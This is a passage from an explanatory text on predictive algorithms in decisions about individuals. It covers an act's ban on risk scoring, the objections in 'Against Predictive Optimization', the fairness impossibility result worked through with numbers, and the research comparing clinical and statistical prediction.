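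The ban applies even if the prediction is accurate, but the word "solely" narrows it considerably. A probation tool would probably fall outside the ban if it combined a neighbourhood score with past convictions and a human officer then weighed the result. The act treats credit scoring as high-risk but does not prohibit it.

### The case against optimising accuracy

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) object to a whole class of decisions they call "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and someone uses that prediction to make a decision about them. The term covers a program that admits students by their predicted grades, but not one that copies admissions officers' past choices, because copying those choices does not involve predicting a future event.

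"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight important applications more closely, including COMPAS. It found at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in all eight. The table summarises the objections, with a judgement on whether a human forecaster would avoid each one.

| Objection | Example | Would a human forecast avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
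| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A pupil is likely to leave school because the family is moving away | Only if the person asks why |
| The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Partly, since people can weigh several goals |
| The training data differ from the people scored | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Sometimes, if the person knows the area |
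| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment | No |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged more Black than white defendants | No, and they are harder to measure |
| A fair chance to contest a decision uses up the time saved | People cannot appeal effectively without an explanation | Partly, because a person can be questioned |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | Families move to a richer area to get a better score | Only if nobody knows what the person looks for |

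The objection about unequal errors rests on a mathematical result. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who are not rearrested, an error rate of 40%. In the second it correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 8 of 80, an error rate of 10%. As long as the base rates differ, no imperfect tool can make all three of these percentages equal across the groups. Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

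Wang and colleagues hold that developers should have to justify these tools. At present, critics have to show that the tools do harm. An earlier draft, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate", while the published abstract says that the category fails on its own terms. The later wording is easier to defend because readers can check it against what developers promise.

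Their most sweeping claim is that they found no real problem in which a decision-maker could choose the best action without knowing about causes. This is a fair criticism of tools for choosing whom to help, but it is less convincing for a yes-or-no decision on a loan with fixed terms.

### Human judgement as the alternative

Decisions made without a statistical score still involve prediction. A judge who detains a man as dangerous is predicting what the man would do if released, and a loan officer who distrusts an applicant is predicting whether the applicant would repay. Defenders of statistical tools argue that people usually predict less accurately than the tools do.

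The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgement with statistical rules for predicting outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violation. The rules did at least as well as the professionals in all but one study.

Later reviews support him, though the average gap is modest. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that rules were 13% more accurate than psychologists' judgements. In hiring, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues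 (2013) found that assessments correlated at 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined them and at 0.28 when experts did.

Meehl recognised that people should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home. However, people overrule formulas too often, for reasons that turn out not to matter, and their judgement also varies from one day to the next.

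These studies measure how well people and rules predict a recorded outcome, so any flaw in the record affects their results. They do not show that professionals make better decisions when given a rule's advice, which the trials with judges tested separately. An average result may not hold in a particular case, as the Wisconsin trial of the PSA showed.

The rules in this literature were also mostly simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that even a formula that gives every feature the same weight often predicts better than experts. The comparison with human judgement therefore supports using a short checklist as much as it supports using machine learning. Wang and colleagues accept that formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as complex models. A checklist also meets their objection about appeals better than a complex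 model does.

Some decisions could be made without individual forecasts. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age of 16 and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. In their example, wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers have to wait longer for a licence. Families cannot plan, because nobody knows when a child will qualify.

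An age limit is also a crude statistical generalisation, since it stops careful 15-year-olds from driving and lets reckless 16-year-olds drive. But it burdens everyone for the same number of years, and a ten-year-old can work out when it will end. A state might reasonably keep it for those reasons even if using the score instead would prevent some accidents, provided it has estimated how many.
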